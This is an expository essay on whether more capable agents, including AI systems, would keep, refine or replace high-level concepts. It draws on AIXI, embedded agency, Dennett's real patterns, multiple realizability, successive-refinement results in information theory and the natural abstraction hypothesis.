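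The choice of machine matters more for an agent that acts. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, AIXI, uses Solomonoff's weights to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. Bennett quotes a finding by Jan Leike and Hutter that dependence on the machine "undermines all existing optimality properties for AIXI". For example, suppose the machine assigns a very short program to the false theory that every unfamiliar action leads to disaster. The agent will never try an unfamiliar action, so it will never see the evidence against the theory.

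Two agents with unlimited computation and identical data could therefore prefer different descriptions of the world. This doesn't show that either would need coarse concepts, because a short program can generate a world in full detail.

### Problems that outgrow any computer

An agent with all the relevant data can still run out of computation. In quantum mechanics, an exact description of n particles with two possible states each generally takes 2ⁿ numbers, so doubling a computer's memory makes room for just one more particle. Thirty particles take about a billion numbers. Fifty take about 10¹⁵, or 18,000 terabytes at 16 bytes per number, and 300 take about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

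This limit applies to ordinary computers that store the full description. Physicists have found much shorter descriptions for many systems, and a quantum computer could represent n such particles with about n components, though measuring those components would still reveal only a small part of the description. The problem is also less severe in classical physics. If every particle affects every other, doubling the number of particles roughly quadruples the work per step. But an agent that is unsure where the particles started would have to follow many possible histories, whose number also grows exponentially.

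### An agent inside the world

An agent with n bits of memory can be in at most 2ⁿ memory states. If the rest of the world can be in more states than that, at least two world states must leave the agent's memory in the same state, so the agent's knowledge of the world is an abstraction, however fast the agent computes. A gram of water contains about 3 × 10²² molecules, so storing even one bit about each would take about 4 billion terabytes.

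The counting argument allows the agent's concepts to be finer than ours. A system could distinguish a trillion kinds of chair and still be far below the limit the argument sets.

Demski and Garrabrant survey the problems of embedded agents, which are part of their own environment. A complete model of the world would include a complete model of the agent, and that part alone would be as big as the agent. They conclude that embedded agents need high-level models of things like tables and chairs. An agent may need several models of the same world at different levels of detail, and must decide when to switch to a more detailed one. These models don't always match, and may even contradict each other.

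Demski and Garrabrant also acknowledge an important exception. A small agent might know the exact laws of physics and the initial state of the universe, if both have short descriptions, but be able to work out their consequences only roughly because it lacks computing power, not data.

Being smaller than the world also undermines the usual guarantees about learning. Many proofs assume that the agent's hypotheses include the true description of the world. Demski and Garrabrant warn that without this assumption, an agent's beliefs may oscillate forever and its estimates of latent variables may be poor. Unlimited computation doesn't solve the problem if the world contains another agent of the same kind. AIXI considers only worlds that a computer program could simulate, but no program can simulate AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI's hypotheses therefore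 exclude any world that contains a second AIXI.

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved that a device inside the universe can't correctly infer everything about that universe. The basic idea is to ask the device, "Will your answer to this question be no?", which it can't answer correctly with either yes or no.

In Wolpert's mathematics, u is a complete history of the universe. A device consists of two functions of u: its setup X(u), which includes the question, and its answer Y(u), which is 1 for yes and −1 for no. The device can infer a quantity Γ(u) if, for each possible value γ, some setup guarantees that the device answers yes exactly when Γ(u) = γ. No device can infer the opposite of its own answer, Γ(u) = −Y(u), because to determine whether Γ(u) = 1, it would have to answer 1 exactly when its answer is −1.

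The proof uses only the definition of a device, so it doesn't depend on chaos or quantum mechanics. In a later paper, Wolpert notes that the same limits would hold in a finite universe, and for agents that could compute more than any Turing machine or send signals faster than light. The proofs rule out Laplace's demon as a device inside the universe it predicts, but they have little bearing on everyday concepts. The question this device can't answer correctly is about its own answer, and a different device might get it right.

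### Budgets in practice

The leading AI systems of 2026 also have more ordinary limits. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested five models on 68 unsolved conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

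In further attempts, some with larger budgets and different setups, Astra solved three more. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the main test. Adamczewski and Bloom conclude that "spending more finds more", though they changed several things at once, so they didn't measure the effect of money alone. But Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures, between two and five at each, without solving any. By 29 October 2026, however, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. Failure within a $300 budget therefore didn't mean that AI couldn't solve a conjecture.

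The models could check how much of their budget remained, and Astra used this information to decide how to use its limited resources, much as a person does. Because of a pricing error, its display showed about $160 spent when the true figure was $300. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the model "paced its work accordingly" and might have behaved differently with the correct figure.

Memory is limited too. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a related test in which each model has a budget of one million output tokens per attempt and the models "compact as necessary". Compacting replaces earlier text with a shorter version, so the model discards some details of its own work to continue.

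Abstractions can save a machine a great deal of work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an OpenAI model's solution to an Erdős problem that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. The Lean version was so long mainly because it had to derive from first principles a deep theorem that the prose version could cite but the Lean library didn't yet contain.

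The comparison is therefore between agents with different resources, all of them limited. In Genewein and Braun's model, greater resources correspond to a higher β, which makes finer distinctions worthwhile, but making them still uses resources. An AI system may also have resources in different proportions from a person's. It could have thousands of times more computation and still have no better measurements for predicting tomorrow's weather. It would then have good reason to revise the concepts that people use to save mental effort, but less reason to revise those that reflect a shortage of data.

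## Would a mind without limits need high-level concepts?

Suppose an agent, like Laplace's demon, had unlimited data and computation. No agent inside the world could have these, for the reasons in the last section, but imagining one helps explain why anyone has concepts such as "belief" or "money". These concepts may only save effort, in which case an unlimited agent could drop them, or they may also capture facts that such an agent would miss without them.

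### Dennett's Martians

The philosopher Daniel Dennett discussed this case in *True Believers* (1981), building on a suggestion by Robert Nozick. He imagined Martians so intelligent that people seem as simple to them as thermostats do to engineers. They see Wall Street as swarms of subatomic particles rather than as brokers, buildings and bids. They can predict days ahead which ink marks will appear on the tape that reports the closing Dow Jones average, without having to suppose that any broker believes or wants anything.

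The Martians were a problem for Dennett's theory of belief. He held that a system has beliefs if others can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as rational. They work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. He called this the intentional stance. He contrasted it with the physical stance, which uses the laws of physics, and the design stance, which assumes that a thing will work as designed. Most people use the design stance to predict when an alarm clock will ring. Since the Martians can predict everyone from the physical stance, people seem to have beliefs only relative to observers who can't do the same.

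Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing "something perfectly objective". Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors by telephone. They predict every movement of his fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords. But he could have moved his fingers differently, or another broker could have placed the order, and the market would have carried on the same way. Martians who don't see this have missed a real pattern. Dennett compared them to someone who doesn't realise that different spark plugs would work in the same engine.

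He also imagined a contest in which a Martian and an Earthling watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. They hear her say that the caller is bringing the boss home within the hour and should pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating every junction and near-collision along the route. To a Martian with no concept of belief, the Earthling's success would look like magic.

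One objection is that the Martian also gets the right answer. A member of Dennett's audience in Oxford added that a Martian who included the Earthling in his calculations would also have foreseen the Earthling's prediction. Dennett answered that the Martian still wouldn't understand how someone with so little information could be right.

The Martians can therefore predict the future perfectly without knowing which details could have been different and left the outcome unchanged. They could also discover this pattern using physics alone. If they repeated the calculation with different finger movements, a different voice or a different broker, they would find that the market hardly changes.

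Dennett also argued that the Martians couldn't lack the concept of belief. A Martian who enters a contest with an Earthling treats the Earthling as someone who expects things and wants to win. Even Martians who never thought of people this way would have to think of themselves and each other this way if they observed, theorised and communicated. Dennett conceded that there might be beings who do none of these things, but he couldn't see why anyone would call them intelligent. His conclusion therefore depends partly on how he defines intelligence. It also applies only to concepts like belief and desire, so it doesn't show that the Martians would need concepts like chair or money.

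### When is a pattern real?

Ten years later, *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) proposed a test for whether a pattern exists in some data. Dennett illustrated it with pictures of 900 dots, in ten rows of 90. Each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white dots, starting with black, which produces five black bars. Random noise then changes some of the dots.

Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, and Dennett calls this complete record the bit map. The sender could instead transmit the rule for the bars and a list of the dots that break it. Identifying one dot among 900 takes about 10 bits, so if nine dots break the rule, the list takes about 90 bits and the rule adds only a little. If a quarter of the dots break the rule, the most efficient code for the exceptions needs about 730 bits. If every dot is as likely to break the rule as to follow it, the rule saves nothing and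 the bars have disappeared.

By Dennett's test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He based this on Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, which counts a series as random if nothing shorter than the series itself can reproduce it. The test doesn't depend on how clever the observer is, so the bars are as real for a Martian as for a person.

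Dennett then applied the idea to the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. Each cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, the cell is on at the next step. Otherwise, it is off. This rule is the entire physics of the Life world, and anyone who knows the state of every cell can use it to predict the future perfectly.

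One arrangement of five cells is called a glider:

```
step 0    step 1    step 2    step 3    step 4
· ■ · ·   · · · ·   · · · ·   · · · ·   · · · ·
· · ■ ·   ■ · ■ ·   · · ■ ·   · ■ · ·   · · ■ ·
■ ■ ■ ·   · ■ ■ ·   ■ · ■ ·   · · ■ ■   · · · ■
· · · ·   · ■ · ·   · ■ ■ ·   · ■ ■ ·   · ■ ■ ■
```

After four steps, the glider's original shape reappears one cell lower and one cell to the right, so after 4,000 steps it will be 1,000 cells lower and 1,000 cells to the right. Updating every cell on a grid large enough for the journey would take about 4 billion updates, since about a million cells would each be updated 4,000 times. Skipping the empty regions and updating only the 25 cells in and around the glider would still take 100,000 updates. All three methods give the same answer.

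The glider belongs to a different ontology from the cells. Cells never move, but a glider persists and travels, even though different cells make it up at different times. Generalisations about gliders also have exceptions, while the rule for cells has none. Stray debris can destroy a glider, and a pattern called an eater can consume one in four steps.

Gliders, eaters and similar parts in the Game of Life can in principle form a general-purpose computer, which could run a chess program. Dennett cites William Poundstone's estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about 10¹³ cells. With cells one millimetre wide, it would fill a screen three kilometres across. Someone who realised that the pattern was playing chess could predict its next move by asking what a good player would do, instead of updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.

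But an unlimited mind doesn't need these shortcuts, since they all serve to save work. Dennett acknowledges in a footnote that predictions from the physical stance "trump" those from the other two but usually require too much computation to be practical, a limit that doesn't apply to the Martians.

Minds without limits don't need gliders to shorten their records either. A cell-by-cell record of the 4,000 steps would take about 4 billion bits, but the five starting cells and Conway's rule are enough to regenerate all of it. That description is also far shorter than the cell-by-cell record, and it doesn't refer to gliders. Gliders pass Dennett's test, so they are real patterns, but a mind that could apply the rule effortlessly wouldn't need to think in terms of them.

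Dennett allows that the same data can contain several real patterns. He imagines Jones and Brown betting on what comes next in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and tolerates many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones regards as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to do more calculation. Both can get rich, because Jones has time to place more bets. If calculation took no time, Jones would lose that advantage and might as well use Brown's pattern.

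### Explanations that cover many cases

Some philosophers defend high-level concepts because such concepts explain many cases at once, whether or not they save effort. In the 1970s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the example of a board with a square hole and a round hole, each one inch across. A square peg slightly less than an inch wide goes through the square hole but not the round one. In principle, someone could deduce this from the position of every atom in the peg and the board. Putnam argued that this deduction wouldn't explain the result, because it would bury the relevant facts among irrelevant ones.

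The relevant facts are that the peg and the board are rigid and have certain shapes and sizes. A square's diagonal is √2 times the length of its side, so a square peg 0.95 inches wide has a diagonal of about 1.34 inches and can't fit through a round hole one inch across.

Even if an unlimited mind could always pick out the relevant facts, the geometrical explanation would still be more general. A deduction about the atoms in one peg covers only that peg, whereas the geometrical one covers every rigid square peg between about 0.71 and 1 inch wide, whether it is oak, steel or ice, including pegs that nobody has made.

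In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) made a similar argument about whole fields of study, such as economics and psychology. One of his examples is Gresham's law, often put as "bad money drives out good". When two kinds of money have the same face value but one is intrinsically worth more, people hoard that kind and spend the other. Fodor accepted that every payment is a physical event. But people can pay with strings of shell beads, dollar bills or signatures on cheques, and whatever these have in common physically has nothing to do with why the law holds.

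Philosophers call a high-level state multiply realizable if it can take different physical forms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the example of pain, which might be a brain state in a mammal, an electronic state in a suitably programmed computer, and a state of green slime in an extraterrestrial.

Fodor imagined an "immortal econophysicist" who waits until the end of history and finds a physical description that fits every payment ever made. The description would still omit kinds of money that could have existed but never did, and a law has to cover those too. If economists instead treated each physical form of money as a separate kind, they would lose Gresham's law as a general statement about money and have an endless list of separate statements about beads, dollar bills and so on.

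A list of money's physical forms could still refine the concept of money, since merging them all would recover the concept. But someone would have to know which forms to merge, and physics has no category that groups them. Fodor concluded that sciences like economics exist "because of the way the world is put together", not because particles are too small for people to study.

### The reductionist reply

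The philosopher Jaegwon Kim used the same variety of physical forms to argue against Fodor. In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992), he considered jade, a name for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If all the samples that geologists had tested happened to be jadeite, they would have learned little about nephrite, so a generalisation about jade would have much less support than it appeared to. By the same reasoning, if pain is physically different in people and in Martians, we may learn nothing about pain in Martians by studying people.

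In *Emergence Unscathed*, McClamrock quotes and rejects Kim's conclusion that high-level concepts such as pain are "disqualified as proper scientific kinds". If Kim is right, scientists should replace a single theory of pain with a separate theory for each physical type of creature.

*Why Is There Anything Except Physics?* (Loewer, 2009) summarises another of Kim's arguments, that high-level causes add nothing to physical ones. If every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, then a broker's belief can cause him to pick up the telephone only if the belief is itself a physical event. Otherwise the movement would have two sufficient causes, which Kim found implausible.

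The jade argument works when nothing makes the different physical forms behave alike. But people accept money because they expect others to accept it, whatever it is made of, so economists can learn something about cheques from evidence about coins. Rigid pegs also behave alike because they keep their shape, whether oak or steel. Kim therefore gives a good reason to distrust some high-level concepts, but "money" and "rigid" can be defended in a way that "jade" can't.

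Loewer takes a position between Fodor's and Kim's. He agrees with Fodor that economic concepts don't match physical ones neatly, but denies that Gresham's law is an additional law beyond those of physics. If two worlds had the same physical facts and physical laws, but Gresham's law were a basic law of nature in only one of them, people would still hoard the same gold coins in both. They would also have hoarded the same coins in both if their governments had printed less paper money, because the physical facts and laws determine that too. The additional law could affect only what would happen if physics were different.

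Loewer also describes two versions of Laplace's demon. The ordinary demon knows the physical state of Germany in the 1920s, when the government was printing huge amounts of paper money, and can calculate every later state. But it may not know that in a particular later state, gold coins have gone out of circulation. The "super Laplacian demon" also knows which physical states count as which economic ones.

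The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that regularities would still look like coincidences from this point of view. His example is John Arbuthnot's finding that more boys than girls were born in London in each of 82 successive years. A demon could trace the physical history of each pregnancy and add up the totals without learning why boys always outnumbered girls. The statistician R. A. Fisher explained the surplus of boys by natural selection. Roughly, more boys than girls die young, so a surplus at birth leaves the sexes about equal in number when they are old enough to have children.

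Loewer answers that the super demon could find such regularities by checking every possible case. For Gresham's law, it could examine all the physical states that count as introducing bad money and see whether each one leads to hoarding. He cautions that some concepts are vague and that a law like Gresham's has exceptions. The demon would therefore also have to know which exceptions count against the law, and nobody has explained how to tell.

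Vagueness may be a serious problem for the super demon. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, argued in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) that concepts like belief have meaning only within approximate theories. He thought it was a mistake to demand definitions that settle how these concepts apply in every possible state of the world. If he was right, there is no complete list of the physical states that count as beliefs, and more knowledge of physics wouldn't supply one.

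### What would a very capable agent keep?

These arguments leave two positions. Either abstractions are only aids for agents that can't do the full calculation, or they record facts about what would happen across many possible cases, which an unlimited mind could also want to know. Loewer's argument supports a modest version of the second, in which physics already determines these facts but a mind that knows only the physics still has to look for them.

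In Genewein and Braun's model, removing an agent's limits does not by itself determine whether it will use abstractions. In the grid example, their agent merged two tasks only because doing so reduced the information it had to process. Without a penalty for processing information, the agent would score equally well whether it treated the tasks as the same or as different, so it would have no reason to prefer either policy.

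Whether an unlimited mind would use high-level concepts therefore depends on its goal. If it only wants to predict one history from complete data, it can manage without them. But if it wants somebody to buy 500 shares of General Motors and doesn't care how, indefinitely many physical events would satisfy its goal equally well. It needs the concept of a share purchase, or something equivalent, to tell whether it has succeeded.

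If abstractions are only aids, a very capable agent should rely on them less as its calculations take fewer resources. It might treat a broker as someone with beliefs when short of time, but otherwise model the broker in more detail and stop using the concept of belief. It should first drop the concepts that cause many errors. It should keep the concept of a glider longer than that of belief, because calculations about a glider are exact as long as nothing gets in its way. Computation takes some resources for every real agent, so even on this view a very capable one would keep some abstractions.

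If abstractions record facts about many possible cases, a mind without limits should keep useful high-level concepts alongside its more detailed models. It would use "money" to work out which changes to a payment would make no difference, even if it could follow every atom. It should be more willing to split a concept like "jade", which covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, because nothing makes them behave alike.

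The second position doesn't imply that the agent would use the same concepts we do. Dennett points out that creatures with different senses or interests might perceive patterns that we can't. He also imagines two people who attribute different beliefs to a woman named Ella. Both predict her behaviour well over the long run, but they disagree about whether she will kill herself. Dennett argues that even if one of them is right about that, there may be no further fact about which of them described her real beliefs. A very capable agent could find real patterns in human behaviour and predict people well, yet disagree with us about what a particular person believes or wants.

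## Do larger budgets refine old concepts or replace them?

An agent whose capacity grows can split an old concept into finer ones, adopt new concepts that cut across it, or drop it. Splitting gives a refinement, meaning that merging the finer concepts recovers the old one exactly. The history of science has examples of all three, although the scientists usually gained new instruments and questions as well as more capacity.

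Jade is the usual example of splitting. Until the 1860s, "jade" functioned like the name of a single natural kind, as Longy notes in *Do we need two notions of natural kind*. According to the American Museum of Natural History's *"Jade" By Any Other Name*, the word comes from a Spanish name for a stone worn in Mesoamerica, and Europeans later applied it to carvings from China. In 1780, the geologist A. G. Werner described the Chinese carving material and named it nephrite. The French chemist Augustin Damour first described jadeite, a different mineral, in *Notice et analyse sur le jade vert* (1863).

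Merging jadeite and nephrite recovers "jade" as geologists now use the word, but not the older Chinese concept of *yu*. *Yu*, usually translated as "jade", has also covered many other stones that people valued for carving (Barnes 2018, *Journal of the British Academy*).

Whales illustrate cross-cutting. People long counted them as fish because they live in the sea and have fins. In 1758, Carl Linnaeus classed them as mammals, which breathe air and suckle their young. The category "mammal" cuts across the category "sea animal" because some mammals live in the sea and others on land. Rebuilding "sea animal" therefore requires combining smaller groups, such as whales and seals, rather than whole classes, such as mammals and birds.

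Many eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning objects gave off a substance called phlogiston, a concept that chemists later dropped. Antoine Lavoisier argued instead that burning objects combine with oxygen, which explained why metals gain weight when they burn. No group of substances in modern chemistry corresponds to phlogiston. But chemists kept part of the old classification, since the materials they had called rich in phlogiston, such as charcoal, are roughly those that combine readily with oxygen.

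When a concept is split, it can be unclear how to apply the old word. The philosopher Julian Schloeder discusses the word "mother" in *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?*. Before doctors could transfer embryos, the woman who produced the egg was always the woman who carried the child. Now they can be two different women, and Schloeder argues that the earlier meaning of "mother" doesn't determine which of them it applies to. Friedrich Waismann described this feature of words in 1945 and called it open texture.

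Supporters of the causal theory of reference, which Saul Kripke first outlined, disagree about words like "gold". They hold that the people who named gold attached the name to everything with the same inner constitution as their samples, so having atomic number 79 settles whether something is gold, even in cases nobody had imagined. Schloeder argues from the discovery of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses, that even names of elements have open texture. If he is right, someone may have to decide which of the new pieces belong to the old concept before an agent can recover that concept by merging them.

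### Extending a coarse description

Information theorists have worked out when an agent can refine its old description without wasting capacity. In *Successive Refinement of Information*, Equitz and Cover (1991) imagined a sender who describes data roughly and later adds detail, as when a blurred image sharpens. The data are successively refinable if, whenever the sender stops, the description is the best possible for the number of bits used so far.

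This can fail even for a single number. Suppose people's heights follow a bell curve with an average of 170 centimetres and a standard deviation of 10. An agent reports only which class a person belongs to, and a listener guesses that the person's height is the average for that class. The agent chooses the class boundaries that minimise the listener's average squared error.

| Bits | Classes | Best boundaries, in centimetres |
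|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 170 |
| 2 | 4 | 160.2, 170, 179.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 152.5, 159.5, 165.0, 170, 175.0, 180.5, 187.5 |

Going from one bit to two splits each class and leaves the old boundary in place. Going from two bits to three moves the boundary at 179.8 centimetres to 180.5. With four classes, a person 180 centimetres tall is in the tallest class and someone of 176 centimetres is not, but with eight classes the two share a class. The agent therefore can't recover its old classes exactly by merging the new ones, although the best merge misclassifies only 3% of people. Equitz and Cover point out that an agent can make the best use of three bits only if it knows in advance that it will have three.

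The problem disappears if the agent describes a long list of heights together instead of one at a time. Equitz and Cover proved that data from a bell curve are then always refinable when the agent measures quality by squared error, and so are any data with finitely many possible values when every mistake counts equally.

They also found the general condition. Let X be the original data, T₁ the best coarse description and T₂ the best fine one. Refinement is possible exactly when the agent can choose T₁ and T₂ so that

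p(t₁, t₂ | x) = p(t₂ | x) p(t₁ | t₂).

Someone who has the fine description T₂ can produce the coarse description T₁ without looking at the data X again. X, T₂ and T₁ then form a Markov chain, written X → T₂ → T₁. This condition is slightly looser than merging, because producing T₁ from T₂ may involve a random choice.

Refinement can also save computation. To find the best 20-bit description in one step, an agent may have to compare the data with about a million candidates. If it first chooses the best of 1,024 coarse descriptions and then the best of 1,024 additions to it, it makes only 2,048 comparisons. Equitz and Cover showed that this works for long lists of data drawn from a bell curve. An agent whose capacity is growing therefore has a reason to build on its old concepts when it can.

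### A label that disappears and comes back

Some data are not refinable, even in long lists. In Equitz and Cover's counterexample, each value is 1, 2 or 3, with 1 and 3 equally common and 2 rare. The error is the distance between the true value and the reported one. If 2 has a 10% probability, their equations give the following results.

| Bits per value | Labels that the best description uses |
|---|---|
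| 0 | 2 only |
| Up to about 0.04 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| About 0.04 to 0.79 | 1 and 3 |
| More than about 0.79 | 1, 2 and 3 |

When the agent has almost no information, 2 is a safe report because it is never wrong by more than 1. Reporting 2 is like the compromise action that Genewein and Braun's agent drops when its capacity grows. With somewhat more information, the agent does better by reporting the end that the value is probably at. With more still, it can pick out the values that really are 2, so it uses that label again with a more precise meaning.

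Suppose the agent uses 0.017 bits per value. When it reports "2", the probability that the value is 2 rises from 10% to 11.1%. When it reports "1" or "3", that probability falls to 8.9%. But at the larger budgets where the agent uses only two labels, the probability is exactly 10% whichever label it reports. The finer description therefore contains no information about whether the value is 2. The coarser description contains a little, so nobody can reconstruct it from the finer one. The amounts are tiny, but this agent gave up a distinction only because its capacity grew.

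### Judging a description by what it reveals

Squared error treats an extra centimetre as equally important whatever the agent wants to know. The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999, judges a description by what it says about a chosen relevant variable. For a mushroom picker, X might be everything visible about a mushroom and Y whether it is safe to eat. The picker's description T depends only on X, and the best one maximises

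I(T; Y), subject to I(X; T) ≤ λ.

Here λ is the number of bits the picker can use. A detail of the mushroom's appearance is worth including only if it helps reveal whether the mushroom is safe. Zaslavsky and colleagues' model of colour words has the same form, with the speaker's impression as X, the colour as Y and the word as T.

Charvin, Catenacci Volpi and Polani (2023), in *Exact and Soft Successive Refinement of the Information Bottleneck*, studied what happens when λ increases and Y stays the same. They compared this to teaching, where a simplified account may be best for beginners, but students who go further sometimes have to unlearn part of it.

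They proved that exact refinement is always possible in three settings:

- X and Y together follow a multi-dimensional bell curve.
- X completely determines Y.
- X and Y have two possible values each, and the agent's budget increases once.

The result for a Y that X completely determines is weaker than it sounds, because the proof uses a description that includes Y some of the time and is otherwise blank. A larger budget only means that the description includes Y more often. Charvin and colleagues don't know whether more interesting descriptions would also refine one another.

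Computer experiments covered other cases, using randomly generated relationships between X and Y. Each label in a description implies certain probabilities for the values of X. Under a mild condition, a fine description can refine a coarse one exactly when the probabilities for every coarse label are a weighted average of those for the fine labels. The descriptions often did not meet this requirement, so refinement was often impossible.

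To measure the size of the failure, Charvin and colleagues used the quantity

min I(X; T₁ | T₂).

This is the number of bits the coarse description adds about X for someone who already has the fine one. The bottleneck method doesn't specify how the two descriptions relate, so "min" means choosing the relationship that makes this number smallest. The number is zero when refinement is exact.

For each problem, the largest loss found between any pair of budgets was typically about 1% of the information in both descriptions together, and never more than 5.4%. It didn't seem to grow when X and Y had more possible values.

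The loss also changed abruptly at certain budgets, often dropping sharply when the finer description gained a label. As λ rises, the best description gains new labels suddenly, much as new colour categories appear in Zaslavsky and colleagues' model. Charvin and colleagues suggest that, if the pattern holds more generally, an organism close to the best trade-off would therefore learn in distinct stages.

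They have not proved that the loss stays small in general, and the largest problem they tried had only 20 values of X and 10 of Y. Their earlier workshop paper, *Successive Refinement and Coarsening of the Information Bottleneck* (2022), also warned that the algorithm might settle on descriptions that are not the best available.

If T₂ exactly refines T₁, an agent with T₂ can do at least as well as one with T₁ on any task that depends on X, including tasks unrelated to Y. Charvin and colleagues derive this from a theorem of Sherman, Stein and Blackwell. For example, a mushroom picker who refined an old description to judge safety better could still use the new one for everything the old one was good for.

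Without exact refinement, the agent has no such guarantee. In the height example, the agent with four classes would always win a bet on whether a person is taller than 179.8 centimetres, but the agent with eight classes would sometimes lose, even though it has more information about height overall.

### When the agent's purpose changes

So far, the agent has always wanted to know the same thing. In *The Multi-layer Information Bottleneck Problem*, Yang, Piantanida and Gündüz (2017) let the relevant variable (what the agent wants to know) change between descriptions, and found a simple case where refinement fails completely.

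In a hypothetical depot, each parcel is heavy or light, and urgent or not. All four combinations are equally likely, so a full description of a parcel takes two bits. At first, the depot charges by weight, so staff need to know only whether a parcel is heavy. Later, it charges by urgency instead.

| What the staff need to know | Description | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | Heavy or light | 1 |
| Urgency | Urgent or not | 1 |
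| Urgency, but they keep the old concept | Both | 2 |

Keeping the old concept uses two bits when one would be enough. The staff can't avoid this by inferring weight from urgency, because the two are independent, and an urgent parcel is as likely to be heavy as light.

Yang and colleagues proved the same for any two independent variables. The most efficient description of one contains no information about the other, because any bits used to describe the other would be wasted. The best description of urgency, however detailed, therefore can't be turned into a useful description of weight.

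The old and new descriptions together contain two bits, and the fine description leaves out one of them. This is a 50% loss on Charvin and colleagues' measure. In their experiments, where only the budget changed, the loss was at most 5.4%.

The loss is smaller if the old purpose and the new one overlap. Suppose heavy and light parcels are still equally common, but weight now usually goes with urgency. The same measure gives these results.

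| How often weight matches urgency | Bits about weight that urgency leaves out | Share of both descriptions together |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.47 | 32% |
| 99% | 0.08 | 7.5% |

Even at 99%, the loss is greater than the largest that Charvin and colleagues found. The comparison isn't controlled, since their problems were random and this one is designed to show the effect. But this problem does show how much information an agent can lose by switching to a purpose that nearly always agrees with the old one.

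Old concepts can survive a new purpose. Yang and colleagues also studied an X that is a single fair bit, with two relevant variables that are unreliable copies of it, one sometimes wrong and the other sometimes missing. Refinement is still possible as long as the finer description has at least as large a budget, because both purposes depend on the same bit. They proved a similar result for one-dimensional bell curves. Refinement can fail when the new purpose depends on a different part of the world.

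Kostina and Tuncel (2017), in *Successive Refinement of Abstract Sources*, analysed the general case, in which each stage can have its own measure of error. They asked how many bits an agent needs in total to meet the new standard if it has already used some of them to meet the old one. Refinement requires no extra bits when this total is no more than the new standard would require by itself. At the depot, the new standard requires one bit by itself, but staff who have already recorded the weight need two in total.

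### Capacity, purpose and evidence

A larger budget lets an agent keep an old concept after the purpose has changed, but doesn't give it a reason to. A depot with two bits per parcel can record both weight and urgency. But if each bit carries a penalty, as in Genewein and Braun's model, the depot does better to drop the concept of weight once no decision depends on it.

The same distinction helps explain the historical examples. A sailor who classifies animals by where they live could use extra capacity to divide sea animals into more kinds, all of which would still belong to the category "sea animal". Anatomists moved whales to another group because they wanted to know how animals' bodies work, and animals with similar bodies can live in different places. Similarly, a carver wants beautiful stone that is suitable for carving, while a mineralogist wants to know what the stone consists of.

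Phlogiston doesn't fit this explanation, because chemists kept trying to explain burning after they dropped the concept. They dropped it because Lavoisier's theory accounted for the evidence better. Neither Equitz and Cover's theory nor the information bottleneck covers this case, because both assume that the agent already knows the relevant probabilities. An agent that is still learning may find that one of its latent variables corresponds to nothing in the world, in which case it has no reason to keep the concept at any budget.

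These results apply to a single agent whose budget or purpose changes. Guarantees between two different agents need further assumptions. The results suggest that changing what matters to an agent threatens its old concepts more directly than changing its capacity, though a change in capacity alone can also make it drop them. If this carries over to AI systems, then to predict whether a system keeps a concept like "consent", it would be more useful to know whether any of its training tasks depend on telling consent from its absence than to know the system's size.

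## When can one agent's concepts be translated into another's?

Suppose Alice has a concept, and Bob models the same part of the world with his own latent variables. Bob can translate Alice's concept if his variables contain enough information to work it out. They may not, even if he and Alice make the same predictions. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a condition on Alice's concept that guarantees a translation, given some assumptions about both agents.

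### Identical predictions from different models

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that two models can make exactly the same testable predictions and still differ completely in their internal structure. This is the problem of indeterminacy, for which Wentworth and Lorell cite a 1975 paper by Quine.

Suppose Alice and Bob are predicting flips of the same coin. Alice believes the coin has a fixed bias, or probability of heads, and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Instead of thinking in terms of bias, Bob imagines an urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball. For each flip, he imagines drawing a ball at random, counts red as heads, and returns the ball with another of the same colour. After three heads and one tail, Bob's urn holds four red balls and two black ones, so he thinks the next flip has a two-thirds chance of being heads. Alice also calculates a two-thirds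 chance.

Alice's latent variable never changes, while Bob's changes after every flip. But they agree about every possible sequence of flips, so no sequence could show which of them has the right model. For the same reason, an AI system could predict people's behaviour well without having a latent variable that matches "consent".

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth thinks such differences will usually be limited in practice, because the physical world lends itself to certain concepts. His natural abstraction hypothesis, quoted on the online forum LessWrong's page *Natural Abstraction*, says that the physical world "abstracts well". For most systems, the information that matters far from the system can be stated in far fewer numbers than a full description of the system, and these short summaries are the concepts people typically use. The hypothesis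 also predicts that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same concepts.

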